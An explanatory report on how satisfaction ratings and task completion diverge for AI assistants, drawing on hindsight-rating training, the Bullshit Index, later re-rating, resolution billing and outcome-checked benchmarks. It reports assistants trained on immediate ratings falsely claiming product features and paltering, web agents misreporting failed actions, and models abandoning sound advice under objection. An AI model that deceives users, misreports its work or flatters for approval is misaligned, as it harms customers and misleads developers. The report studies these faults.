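An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, since no other decision scores below 0. These customers would have done better to buy nothing, yet they gave the assistant almost perfect ratings. The hindsight assistants' utility of 0.18 is only a little better than buying nothing, though the average can't reach 1 when some customers have no suitable product.

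The third row is the best evidence that an imperfect simulator can work, because a small model that simulates outcomes less accurately still produced most of the improvement. But a table determined whether a product was suitable, so the outcomes were fairly easy to simulate, even for a weak model.

The pattern was the same for restaurants and courses, where the researchers trained Llama-3-8B. Training in the shop also affected how truthfully the model answered unrelated questions. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognize false statements, Llama-3-8B scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after training on hindsight ratings. The differences on a test of sycophancy were very small.

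### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online, who took about five minutes each. Every participant had to find a product with a given feature. They could ask about the feature or the price and read replies the model had written in advance. They decided whether to buy, then immediately rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

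| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants received practically the same immediate ratings, so a company that compared them at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the truthful one. These ratings did not correlate significantly with utility for the assistant trained on them, but did for the other.

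Real people rated the truthful assistant about as highly as the deceptive one, even before they knew the outcome. This is also encouraging because satisfaction was much lower with the truthful assistants in the simulations, which suggested that a company that wanted a truthful assistant would have to accept less satisfied customers.

The hindsight rating and the regret rate don't independently confirm the utility score, because all three depend heavily on whether the product had the right feature. The participants also weren't spending their own money, and they learned the outcome within minutes. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 shows how people react when they find out that an assistant misled them, but they might rate the assistant differently after living with the wrong television for a year.

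### How far the simulation results extend

Both assistants were small models from 2023 and 2024, and every rating used in training came from a language model. Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customers against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's choice in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten out of ten is encouraging, but it is also consistent with a true agreement rate as low as 70%. Comparing the model with the majority also doesn't show how much individuals disagreed.

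Raters given hindsight can also miss errors if the simulation leaves something out. In one failure, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but an assistant trained on partial hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it, for a utility of 770/950, or about 0.81. A rater with partial hindsight would learn that the racks were adjustable but not that a cheaper dishwasher also had them, and so would have no reason to mark the assistant down.

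The consequences in these experiments were also unusually easy to simulate. A product either has a feature or lacks it, and the customer finds out after one step. For the broken kettle, the simulator would need the shop's payment records. If it had only the information that refunds usually arrive, it would simulate a refund whether or not the assistant had issued one. Predicting how a career change will turn out is much harder still. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when decisions have several stages or long-term effects.

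### How immediate ratings changed the assistant's claims

*Machine Bullshit*, which shares four authors with *RLHS*, looked more closely at what the assistants trained on immediate ratings had learned. In each of the 1,200 test scenarios, the researchers took the cheapest product and changed the hidden table's entry for the feature the customer wanted. They then counted how often Llama-3-8B claimed the product had that feature.

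| What the table listed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant's claims were almost useless to the customer. If the three cases are equally common, a claim that a product had the feature was right 73% of the time before training and 39% afterwards. A customer who picked products at random would be right 33% of the time.

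One possible explanation is that training made the model worse at reading the table. To test this, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probability it gave to each answer as a measure of its belief. They then calculated a *Bullshit Index*, based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

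Here p is the model's probability that a statement is true, y is 1 if the model tells the customer the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false, and r is the correlation between p and y. An honest model scores close to 0, and so does a consistent liar, whose claims are the reverse of its beliefs. A model whose claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs scores 1.

Training raised the index by about 0.29. The model's probabilities still reflected the table better than its claims did, so confusion doesn't seem to be the main reason for the false claims. Better product information therefore probably wouldn't make such an assistant more honest.

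The researchers also estimated how different kinds of misleading language affected customers' purchases. Empty rhetoric, such as describing a car as full of charm and adventure, had no significant effect on utility before or after training. Paltering, such as when an investment adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks, was associated with a fall in utility of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards. A form that covered only whether each statement was true could miss paltering completely.

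These categories are less reliable than the counts of false claims, because people rarely agree on what counts as rhetoric or paltering. Agreement among human judges was no higher than 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge that labeled the replies matched the human majority 70% to 90% of the time. The study also didn't test the assistants trained on hindsight ratings, so it can't show whether hindsight reduces paltering.

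### Asking real users again later

A developer could wait for the real consequences instead of simulating them. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026) built BITE, a browser extension that prompts people to rate the same conversation twice. It works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and covers nine topics, including shopping, travel and homework. After a conversation on one of these topics, the user gets a pop-up for rating qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness.

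The extension then monitors the user's Gmail for a related message, such as a booking confirmation for a trip they asked ChatGPT to help plan. When it finds one, BITE shows the user the original conversation, asks whether it influenced their decision and lets them rate it again.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks and re-rated 71 of the 182 recorded conversations, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in 8, while accuracy fell in 20 and rose in 3. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force. Another read several academic papers after a conversation about a school project and raised the accuracy score.

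This is weak evidence that later ratings are generally lower. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it wouldn't have been after a standard correction for testing five qualities. Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations, and two days is too short to see how most important decisions turn out. Nobody trained a model on the ratings. The study's main contribution is a working method for collecting them.

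Later ratings can also be wrong. People who know how a decision turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the result was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. They may rate a sensible investment that lost money through bad luck lower than a reckless one that paid off. An assistant trained on such ratings could learn to recommend gambles that usually succeed but occasionally ruin someone, especially if those who are ruined don't submit ratings.

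### The costs of waiting

The most obvious drawback is that many second ratings are never collected. BITE's participants earned between $40 and $100, but 61% of their conversations had none. Some of the gap probably comes from how the extension finds related emails. It counts two texts as related only if the words they share make up more than half of all the different words in the two combined. Two texts with 100 different words each would need to share at least 67, and a chat about a holiday and a hotel's confirmation email may well share fewer. BITE also can't detect what people do on their phones or in person.

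Asking everyone on a fixed date works better, at least with paid participants. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), about 95% of the paid participants returned after two to three weeks. Unpaid users would probably reply much less often, and those with the worst results may have stopped using the product. Approval of Claude was low when users regretted acting on its advice, but that finding covers only users who came back and said so.

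Privacy is another problem, because a system has to know what users are doing to prompt them at the right moment. BITE reads their email and records which websites they visit. It keeps the browsing history on the user's computer and asks permission each time to share the part between the two ratings. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three of the eight wanted finer control, such as choosing which web addresses to share. People with medical or relationship problems may be the least willing to share such records, so there could be the least data on cases where bad advice does the most harm.

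Later results also have causes other than the assistant's advice, as Luettgau and colleagues showed in a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. At the follow-up, about 76% of the advice group said they had followed its advice, and those who had rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better.

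This result is weak evidence that the advice helped, because people in the control group who followed the assistant's suggestions about hobbies also gave ratings about one point higher than those who didn't. Well-being at the follow-up did not differ between the advice and control groups either. One explanation is that people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better afterwards. A developer who trained on the later ratings alone would reward the assistant for its users' motivation.

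If these other causes are unrelated to what the assistant said, they only add noise, which more data can average out, though it can take a lot. Suppose one version of an assistant raises later ratings by 0.1 points, and other causes make individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1. A developer would need about 1,600 rated conversations for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If motivated users also tend to get more concrete advice, more data won't remove the resulting bias, and the developer would have to assign different kinds of advice at random.

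The same trial shows why waiting to measure outcomes can still be worthwhile. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. An immediate measure would have penalized the assistant for a temporary effect of discussing something difficult.

Finally, waiting slows down learning. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o four days after its rollout started, so ratings from two months later would have come too late for that decision. Spotify has a similar problem with new podcasts, because it wants to recommend shows that people will still be listening to 60 days later. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses complete records from older podcasts to learn how early listening predicts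 later listening, then updates its estimate for each new show as the days pass. In a live test it did better than a version without these early signs, and Spotify now uses it.

An AI developer could similarly treat early reactions as provisional evidence and correct them as later results arrive. This works best when good and bad outcomes look different early on. A podcast that people will abandon often loses some listeners in the first week. But a customer whose refund the assistant never issued behaves much like one whose refund is on its way, until the day the money should have arrived.

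## AI assistants for which both satisfaction and task completion were measured

Besides collecting satisfaction scores, companies can record whether a customer came back, whether a program ran or whether an order went through, and they don't always have to wait weeks for the result. When both kinds of measure exist for the same assistant, they are usually positively correlated, but often too weakly to infer from one person's rating whether that person's task succeeded.

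### Klarna's customer service chatbot

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing as much work as 700 full-time staff (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's *Klarna*, a promotional page, gives results for the chatbot's first month. It had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Customers were about as satisfied as they were with human agents, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers finished their errands in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before.

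If these figures are right, the satisfaction score missed a real improvement. A company that looked only at satisfaction would have concluded that the chatbot was no better than its staff at solving problems.

OpenAI doesn't explain how Klarna counted repeat inquiries, which also fall when customers give up. The satisfaction comparison may also be unfair, because the chatbot and the staff probably handled different problems. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the chatbot and found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person. He praised it for not making things up but described it as basically a filter in front of customer support.

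When a filter sends a chatbot only easy problems, its satisfaction score can match that of human agents even if they would do better on the same problems. Suppose human agents please 90% of customers with easy problems and 60% of those with hard ones, while the chatbot pleases 75% of its customers. If half the problems left for the human agents are hard, they also average 75%. The chatbot then appears "on par" with them, although they would have pleased 90% of its customers.

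In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that Klarna was recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. The change was smaller than many headlines suggested, as the new scheme had started with two freelance agents and a spokesperson said that Klarna was "very much still AI-first". By November, according to the trade publication CXM (2025), the company said that the chatbot was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million.

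Siemiatkowski's remarks, as Ivanova reports them, include no satisfaction or resolution figures, so it is unclear whether either measure had fallen or whether he was describing a problem that showed up in neither.

### What vendors charge for as a resolution

Some vendors of AI service agents charge for each problem the agent resolves. But the vendor usually sees only the conversation, so it has to infer from what the customer does there whether the problem was resolved.

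Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* distinguishes "hard" resolutions, which usually require the customer to confirm that the problem is solved, from "soft" ones, which require only that the customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom charges for both. In a forum thread titled *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, the company explained that it bills for a resolution when the customer gets an answer from Fin, its AI agent, and doesn't ask for further help. It also corrected an earlier statement it had made at an event, clarifying that a later reply from a human colleague does not by itself cancel the charge.

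Zendesk, a competitor, says its clients pay only for requests that the AI agent resolved without passing the customer to a person. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a rule for messaging. After 72 hours of inactivity, the company counts a resolution if an AI evaluation has found the agent's response relevant and the conversation ended in one of several ways, such as the customer clicking "Yes, problem solved" or opening a suggested help article. If the customer gave no feedback, an AI model evaluates the conversation.

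The AI check is an improvement on an older rule. Zendesk used to count an automatic reply to a support ticket as a resolution if neither the customer nor a human agent replied within 72 hours, so an open problem could be counted as resolved because the support team was slow to answer. In a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one client pointed out that replies may take longer than 72 hours in busy seasons. The client had checked 100 real tickets and found that about 30% had not been resolved automatically, though one client's count can't show how common the error was.

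All these rules would probably count the broken kettle case as a success. The customer reads that a refund is on its way and closes the chat, which counts as a soft resolution, or a hard one if the customer also clicks "yes". A relevance check wouldn't help, because a promise of a refund is relevant to a request for one. Like a satisfaction form, these rules don't measure whether the customer received the refund, but here the vendor treats the customer's silence as a sign of success.

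Charging per resolution also gives the vendor a reason to prefer that customers give up silently. Suppose an agent solves 500 of 1,000 problems, 300 customers ask for a person, and 200 give up without saying so. The vendor can charge for 700 resolutions, because customers who give up silently count as resolved. If a redesign makes the button for human help harder to find, and 100 more customers give up instead of asking for a person, the vendor can charge for 800, though the agent still solves only 500.

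The rules exclude failures that customers notice at once and complain about. Clients can also see how much of the figure depends on customers' silence, because Intercom's *Fin AI Agent report* lists assumed and confirmed resolution rates separately. But a customer who discovers the problem a week later may start a new conversation. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), an Intercom client asked the company to report such cases, and noted that even customers who confirm a resolution may later find that it didn't work. The requested measure is the repeat-contact version of first-contact resolution, which has its own gaps but is much harder to score well on by making promises.

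### Real users of a cooking and repair assistant

The most detailed comparison involving real users comes from TWIZ-v2, an assistant for recipes and do-it-yourself projects that was available to all Amazon Alexa users in the US. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) covers 30,000 of its conversations. The assistant helped people choose a task and then led them through it step by step. At the end it asked for a rating from 1 to 5, and users rated about 5,000 of the conversations.

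People who started a task gave an average rating of 3.84, compared with 3.05 for those who didn't, and people who reached the end gave 4.17. But the correlation between how far someone got and how they rated the conversation was only 0.26, which means that progress accounts for about 7% of the variation in the ranking of conversations by rating. Of the 39 features the researchers tested, including how much users said and how long they took to reply, progress had the strongest correlation with ratings.

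Part of the reason is that progress is a rough measure of the outcome. Someone who opens a recipe to see whether it needs eggs may leave satisfied after one step, while someone who taps through to the last step may never cook anything. The assistant also could not check how the dish turned out. Low satisfaction may also cause low progress, since people who dislike an assistant are likely to abandon it early. If so, the correlation overstates how much users reward an assistant for getting them to the end.

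The researchers then had three annotators read 100 of the conversations and rate them from the user's point of view. When ratings were grouped into negative (1 or 2) and positive (3 to 5), the annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time but with the users only 61% of the time. The sample contained 20 conversations at each user rating, so someone who marked every conversation positive would have agreed with the users 60% of the time, almost as often as the annotators did.

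Ferreira and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the annotators' stricter standards, citing an average rating of 2.7 from annotators and 3.4 from users. But 3.4 is the average for all rated conversations. In the sample of 100, the users' average must have been 3.0, so strictness explains less of the disagreement than the comparison suggests. A more likely reason is that the annotators couldn't see what happened in the kitchen.

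Developers often treat agreement between paid raters as a sign of good training data. These annotators' ratings correlated at 0.70 with one another but only 0.24 with those of the people who had used the assistant.

### Thumbs and completion in Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft's researchers found a much closer match between satisfaction and task completion, also with real users. *Working with AI* used Bing Copilot conversations from January to September 2024. A language model sorted them into 332 work activities, such as writing commercial material or responding to customer inquiries. The researchers compared each activity's share of positive thumbs ratings with its share of conversations in which a language model judged that Copilot had completed the task. The correlation across activities was above 0.75.

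That figure shows that Copilot tended to get more thumbs-ups for the kinds of work it completed more often. It did worse on both measures at creating images and analyzing data than at writing and explaining. Because the figure describes kinds of work, not conversations, it doesn't show that a thumbs-up for a particular conversation means the task was completed.

The correlation between approval and task completion can be much higher across activities than within one. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of completed tasks and 50% of incomplete ones. An activity with 90% completion then gets 77% approval, one with 50% completion gets 65%, and one with 10% gets 53%. Approval and completion are perfectly correlated across the three activities, but within the middle one, the correlation between individual ratings and completion is only about 0.31.

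The completion measure is also weak for single conversations. Tomlinson, one of the study's researchers, and a colleague, Hicke, tested the classifier on a public set of chats. The classifier's agreement with two human judges was 0.29 and 0.12, where 0 is chance, and the judges' agreement with each other was only 0.25. People who read a transcript often can't tell whether the user got what they needed, so it isn't surprising that a model can't either. Averaging over thousands of conversations removes much of this random error, which helps explain how two measures that are poor for single conversations can agree well about an activity. It doesn't remove errors that both measures share, such as those caused by believing a confident false answer.

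### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the nonprofit AI evaluator METR compared developers' estimates of the time AI saved them with the time their tasks took. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer when they could use AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%.

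The developers were skilled, had finished their work, and were answering a direct question about the outcome. But they had nothing to compare their time with, because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without. A user who says that an assistant saved an hour is making the same kind of guess. However, the trial measured impressions of speed, not satisfaction, and a developer could reasonably prefer a slower method that takes less concentration.

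The slowdown is out of date, although a better tool doesn't make people better at judging how much time it saves. In February 2026 METR reported early results from a second experiment, begun in August 2025. Developers who had taken part in the first trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, though both ranges included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks they most wanted AI for. This probably made AI look less useful than it was, and METR concluded that developers were likely getting more of a speedup than in early 2025.

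### Simulated users who could check a website

Experiments with simulated users can record the outcome exactly, although the satisfaction ratings don't come from people. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models as web-browsing agents on 74 tasks, such as booking a stay or hiring a freelancer. A language model, GPT-5.6-terra, played all the users, taking on 44 personas, such as a retired person on a low income, and phrasing each request as that person might. It then rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5 and judged whether the agent had done the task.

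Separately, the researchers checked the result against the original task. For tasks that required an action, a program inspected a copy of the website, so a polite reply couldn't affect the verdict.

The two measures disagreed in both directions. When an agent fully completed a task for a persona, the simulated user gave the top rating 62.7% of the time and a 3 or lower 25.9% of the time. When an agent failed to complete an action, the simulated user still thought it was done 56% of the time, but only 27% of the time after seeing what had changed on the website.

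To find out why, Li and colleagues looked at 343 actions that failed for a persona but succeeded when the same agent received the original instruction.

| What happened | Cases | Rating at first | Thought it was done | Rating after checking the site | Still thought it was done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped because the user had asked it to | 138 | 3.69 | 62% | 1.86 | 7% |
| The agent failed and misreported the result | 75 | 3.47 | 55% | 2.63 | 33% |
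| The agent failed and reported the result accurately | 130 | 3.13 | 41% | 2.31 | 24% |

The last two rows resemble the kettle case. Agents that misreported a failure got higher ratings than those that admitted it, and the advantage shrank only slightly when users saw the website. The comparison isn't randomized, so the two groups may have involved different tasks.

The first row shows a fault in the completion measure. In these cases a cautious user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, and the agent rightly stopped before sending anything. The automatic check recorded a failure because the original task included sending. For these users the first rating was more accurate than the check. The second rating dropped so far partly because the simulated user also had the original instruction to send.

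The rating at the end of the task was only a fair guide to whether an action had succeeded. When one successful and one failed action are picked at random, the successful one has the higher rating 62% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance. For ratings given after the user had seen the website, the figure was 76%. Showing raters the consequences made their ratings a better guide, as it did in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop.

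Li and colleagues caution that simulated ratings can't replace those of real users, and their own check supports this. Two people rated 990 of the results on the same scale. Their ratings exactly matched the simulated user's only about 37% of the time, though they were within one point almost 80% of the time. The simulated ratings could also be inconsistent. In one task, two agents stopped before sending a job offer, as the user had asked, but the same persona gave one a 5 and the other a 2.

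### Simulated users with stated needs

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used simulated users. An AI judge scored whether each assistant met the needs the user expressed during the conversation, such as a request for a plain explanation, and the users weren't asked for an overall rating. A separate score covered the task itself. The study tested 20 models on 806 tasks in fields including health, coding, finance and customer service.

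Some models did well on one score and poorly on the other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol came second for meeting needs but fifteenth for completing tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 came first for tasks and fifth for needs. In customer service, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.68 between the two measures across the 20 models. Without two models that did badly on both, the correlation drops to about 0.32. A score for how well an assistant responds to its users may therefore identify a bad assistant but be of little help in choosing between good ones.

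The gap also depended on the customer. Assistants completed the most customer service tasks for a persona who doubted their own memory (an average score of 78.7), but met that persona's needs least often (an average of 37.1). This customer wanted the assistant to check a fact against the account or order record, and an assistant could complete the official procedure without doing so. The customer was asking for evidence that the outcome was right, so the need was not only about tone.

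In 43.8% of the coding conversations that produced a working program, the assistant left at least one of the user's needs partly or wholly unmet. One assistant wrote a correct program but wrongly explained what one step did. Testing the program can't reveal that error, and a user who needed the explanation probably couldn't spot it.

The finance tasks show how meeting a user's expressed needs can make advice worse. In one conversation, GPT-6 Astra recommended a put option, a contract that protects an investor against a falling price. The client objected without offering new facts, and the assistant withdrew the recommendation. Its score against the experts' criteria fell from 64.8 to 53.4, but it got full credit for meeting all three of the client's needs. After the objection, the models together abandoned 16 of the 17 answers that had initially matched the experts' preference. Other answers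 may also have been reasonable, but an unsupported objection is a poor reason to abandon the experts' answer.

As in PersonaCUABench, completing a task didn't always mean the same thing to the customer and the company. In one case, 17 models correctly restored a customer's service but then transferred the customer to a manager instead of closing the case, as company policy required.

### When satisfaction can stand in for completion

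Satisfaction is most useful as a substitute for task completion when users see the result before rating it and the company compares large groups of tasks handled by the same assistant. Microsoft could reasonably use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to learn that Copilot was worse at making images than at writing, because a bad image is obvious and the assistant's manner probably didn't change much between the two kinds of request.

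Satisfaction is a poor substitute for task completion when judging single conversations or comparing two versions of an assistant that differ in manner. In the earlier example, users approve of 80% of completed tasks and 50% of incomplete ones. If the assistant completes 70% of its tasks, its approval is 71%. A new version that completes 75% would raise approval to 72.5%. A version that still completes 70%, but is charming enough that users approve of 60% of incomplete tasks, would raise it to 74%. A company choosing by approval would pick the charming version, even though satisfaction and completion were related in its data.

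A company can check for this by comparing ratings with its own records, such as which refunds it paid. If the share of failed tasks that get a thumbs-up rises from one version to the next, the two versions' approval figures are not comparable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, the company would need about 390 rated failures from each version, or about 1,300 rated conversations per version if 30% of tasks fail. The records also have to show what the customer asked for. Otherwise, when an assistant stopped for approval as the customer had asked, the company would count the task as a failure and wrongly attribute the customer's satisfaction to the assistant's manner.

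## Training on automatically checked results

A company that compares ratings with its payment records can also train the assistant on the records. The reward then depends on whether a program confirms the result, so nobody has to judge the conversation. Developers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), and they use it mostly for mathematics and code.

### How a check becomes a reward

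RLVR replaces the reward model in RLHF with a checking program, as *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explains. The assistant writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. A training algorithm then makes the passing answers more likely.

For a mathematics problem whose answer is 1/2, the checking program extracts the assistant's final answer, simplifies it and compares it with 1/2, so 0.5 also passes. For code, the usual check is a set of *unit tests*, which run the code on inputs with known results. For instance, a function that calculates refunds might have to return $35 for the broken kettle.

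GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward of its group of answers, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing answer gets +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every answer gets 0 and the assistant learns nothing from the prompt.

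RLVR therefore has different difficulties from RLHF. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), RLHF has to infer a reward from noisy human judgments, while RLVR has a less noisy reward but may rarely produce a success.

Nathan Lambert and colleagues helped establish the method with their Tülu 3 models in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it on a large scale for its reasoning model R1 in 2025. The method is appealing partly because a program gives the same score every time and needs almost no computing power. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a learned reward model is only an approximation, with flaws the assistant can exploit.

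Checking programs make mistakes too, mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested several on 750 answers to mathematics problems chosen because their solutions are hard to check. The strictest program accepted 10% of the correct answers, while the best accepted 68% and none of the wrong ones. A reward model trained for mathematics, at its most lenient setting, accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

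### Checking a customer-service task

There is no single correct way to word a refund, but issuing one leaves a record. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses such records to test customer-service assistants for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The assistant can look up and change database records and has to follow the company's written policy. A language model plays the customer, who can't see what the assistant does in the database.

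In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The shop's policy allows only one of these, and the customer prefers whichever saves more money but wants to know both amounts. The correct result is a return of the bottle. The reward is

r = r(action) × r(output)

where r(action) is 1 if the final database exactly matches the correct one, and r(output) is 1 if the assistant's messages contain the required information, here the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Both have to be 1 for the assistant to pass.

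An assistant that warmly promised a return without entering it would get 0, because the database wouldn't have changed. The broken kettle case lacked this check. Even so, the check can't show whether the money reached the customer's account, because the shop's database only changes the order's status to "return requested".

Yao and colleagues say that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. An assistant could break the shop's rules by entering the return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass. The program only searches for the two figures, so an assistant that mixed them up would also pass. The instructions describe the customer as "in debt and sad today", but the reward doesn't depend on how kindly the assistant responds.

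This kind of check takes a lot of work to prepare, because each task must have exactly one correct result. Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times to find ambiguous instructions. Even so, four of the 40 GPT-4o failures they examined came from mistakes in the task. Sierra, the customer-service AI company where the test originated, later released *τ³-Bench*, which includes further corrections to the old tasks.

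### Passing once and passing every time

Assistants with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they complete a given task, which matters because a customer gets only one attempt. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced *pass^k* ("pass hat k"), the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it passes c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The final score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

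Programmers more often use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That makes sense when someone can test several programs and keep the one that works. Suppose two assistants each try two tasks four times:

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds completed | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Flight changes completed | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| pass^1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass^2 | 50% | 17% |
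| pass^4 | 50% | 0% |
| pass@2 | 50% | 83% |

A company could safely let assistant A handle refunds while its staff handle flight changes. It couldn't rely on assistant B for either task, although B scores higher on pass@2.

In 2024 GPT-4o passed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every attempt had been equally likely to fail, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

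Newer models have nearly solved some of the later tasks. τ²-bench added technical support for phone customers, and *MUA-RL* (2025) describes how the customer in these tasks can also act on the system. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists 99.3% as the best score on them.

Banking tasks are still difficult. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, extended the test to assistants that must find the rules in a collection of 698 documents. Each banking task requires information from 18.6 of them on average. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that in March 2026 the best model had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later scored 37.4% and 20.6%. The highest score listed in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* is 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max, and two other models are within a point of it.

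Sierra found that many models carry out the right actions and then add something the customer didn't ask for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement. The database check counts this as a failure, even though a customer might well appreciate the extra effort and rate it highly.

### Checks compared with learned judgments

Tao and colleagues trained the same model on the same mathematics problems with three different rewards. One came from a checking program, one from the mathematical reward model, and one combined the two. The model was Qwen3-4B, which had first learned from worked examples. They trained it on 2,000 problems with answers that were easy to check, and separately on 2,000 with answers that were hard to check. These are the percentages of test problems it then solved:

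| Reward | Easy-to-check training: easy tests | Easy-to-check training: hard tests | Hard-to-check training: easy tests | Hard-to-check training: hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Checking program | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Both | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

"Easy" and "hard" here also describe how easily a program can check a test's answers. For the hard tests, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with the correct ones.

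Training with the checking program gave slightly better results than training with the reward model when the program could recognize correct answers. When it often couldn't, the trained model did slightly worse on the easy tests than it had before this training. With a second model, OctoThinker-8B, neither reward was consistently better. The combined reward gave the best result in every column of the table.

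This comparison probably understates the advantage of checks over users' ratings. The reward model in this experiment scored mathematics, so it was meant to estimate the same thing the program checked, whereas a model that predicts hearts or thumbs-ups estimates users' approval.

In the closest test with judgments from people, by Wen and colleagues, training on true answers raised accuracy but did little for raters' approval. *SpeakRL* (2025) trained assistants to make bookings and found that reinforcement learning with a checked result beat training on pairwise preferences. It also found that asking for missing information increased the share of tasks completed. By contrast, Meta's training on hearts halved the number of questions the assistant asked.

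Learned judgments can still add information to an automatic check. Unit tests can't distinguish between two programs that both pass, or between a failing program that is nearly correct and one that is far from correct. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes a reward model that scores a coding agent's work without running the code. Agents trained using this model solved a share of real software problems 3 percentage points higher than agents trained on test results.

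### Combining a check with a judgment

In Tao and colleagues' experiment, the program's check determines which range an answer's combined reward falls into, and the reward model's score determines where in that range it falls. With ranges of ±0.05, answers that fail the check score between −0.05 and 0.05, and answers that pass score between 0.95 and 1.05. Every answer that passes therefore scores higher than every answer that fails, however the reward model rates them. A simple weighted sum doesn't guarantee this, and Tao and colleagues found that it made training unstable.

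However, this method could cause trouble if the judgment came from users. When all eight attempts fail, the assistant can learn only from the differences between the failures. This is useful in mathematics because some rejected answers are partly or even completely right, and Tao and colleagues found that ranking the failures helped more than ranking the successes. But if customers ranked eight conversations in which a refund was never paid, the assistant would learn to fail in the way customers like most.

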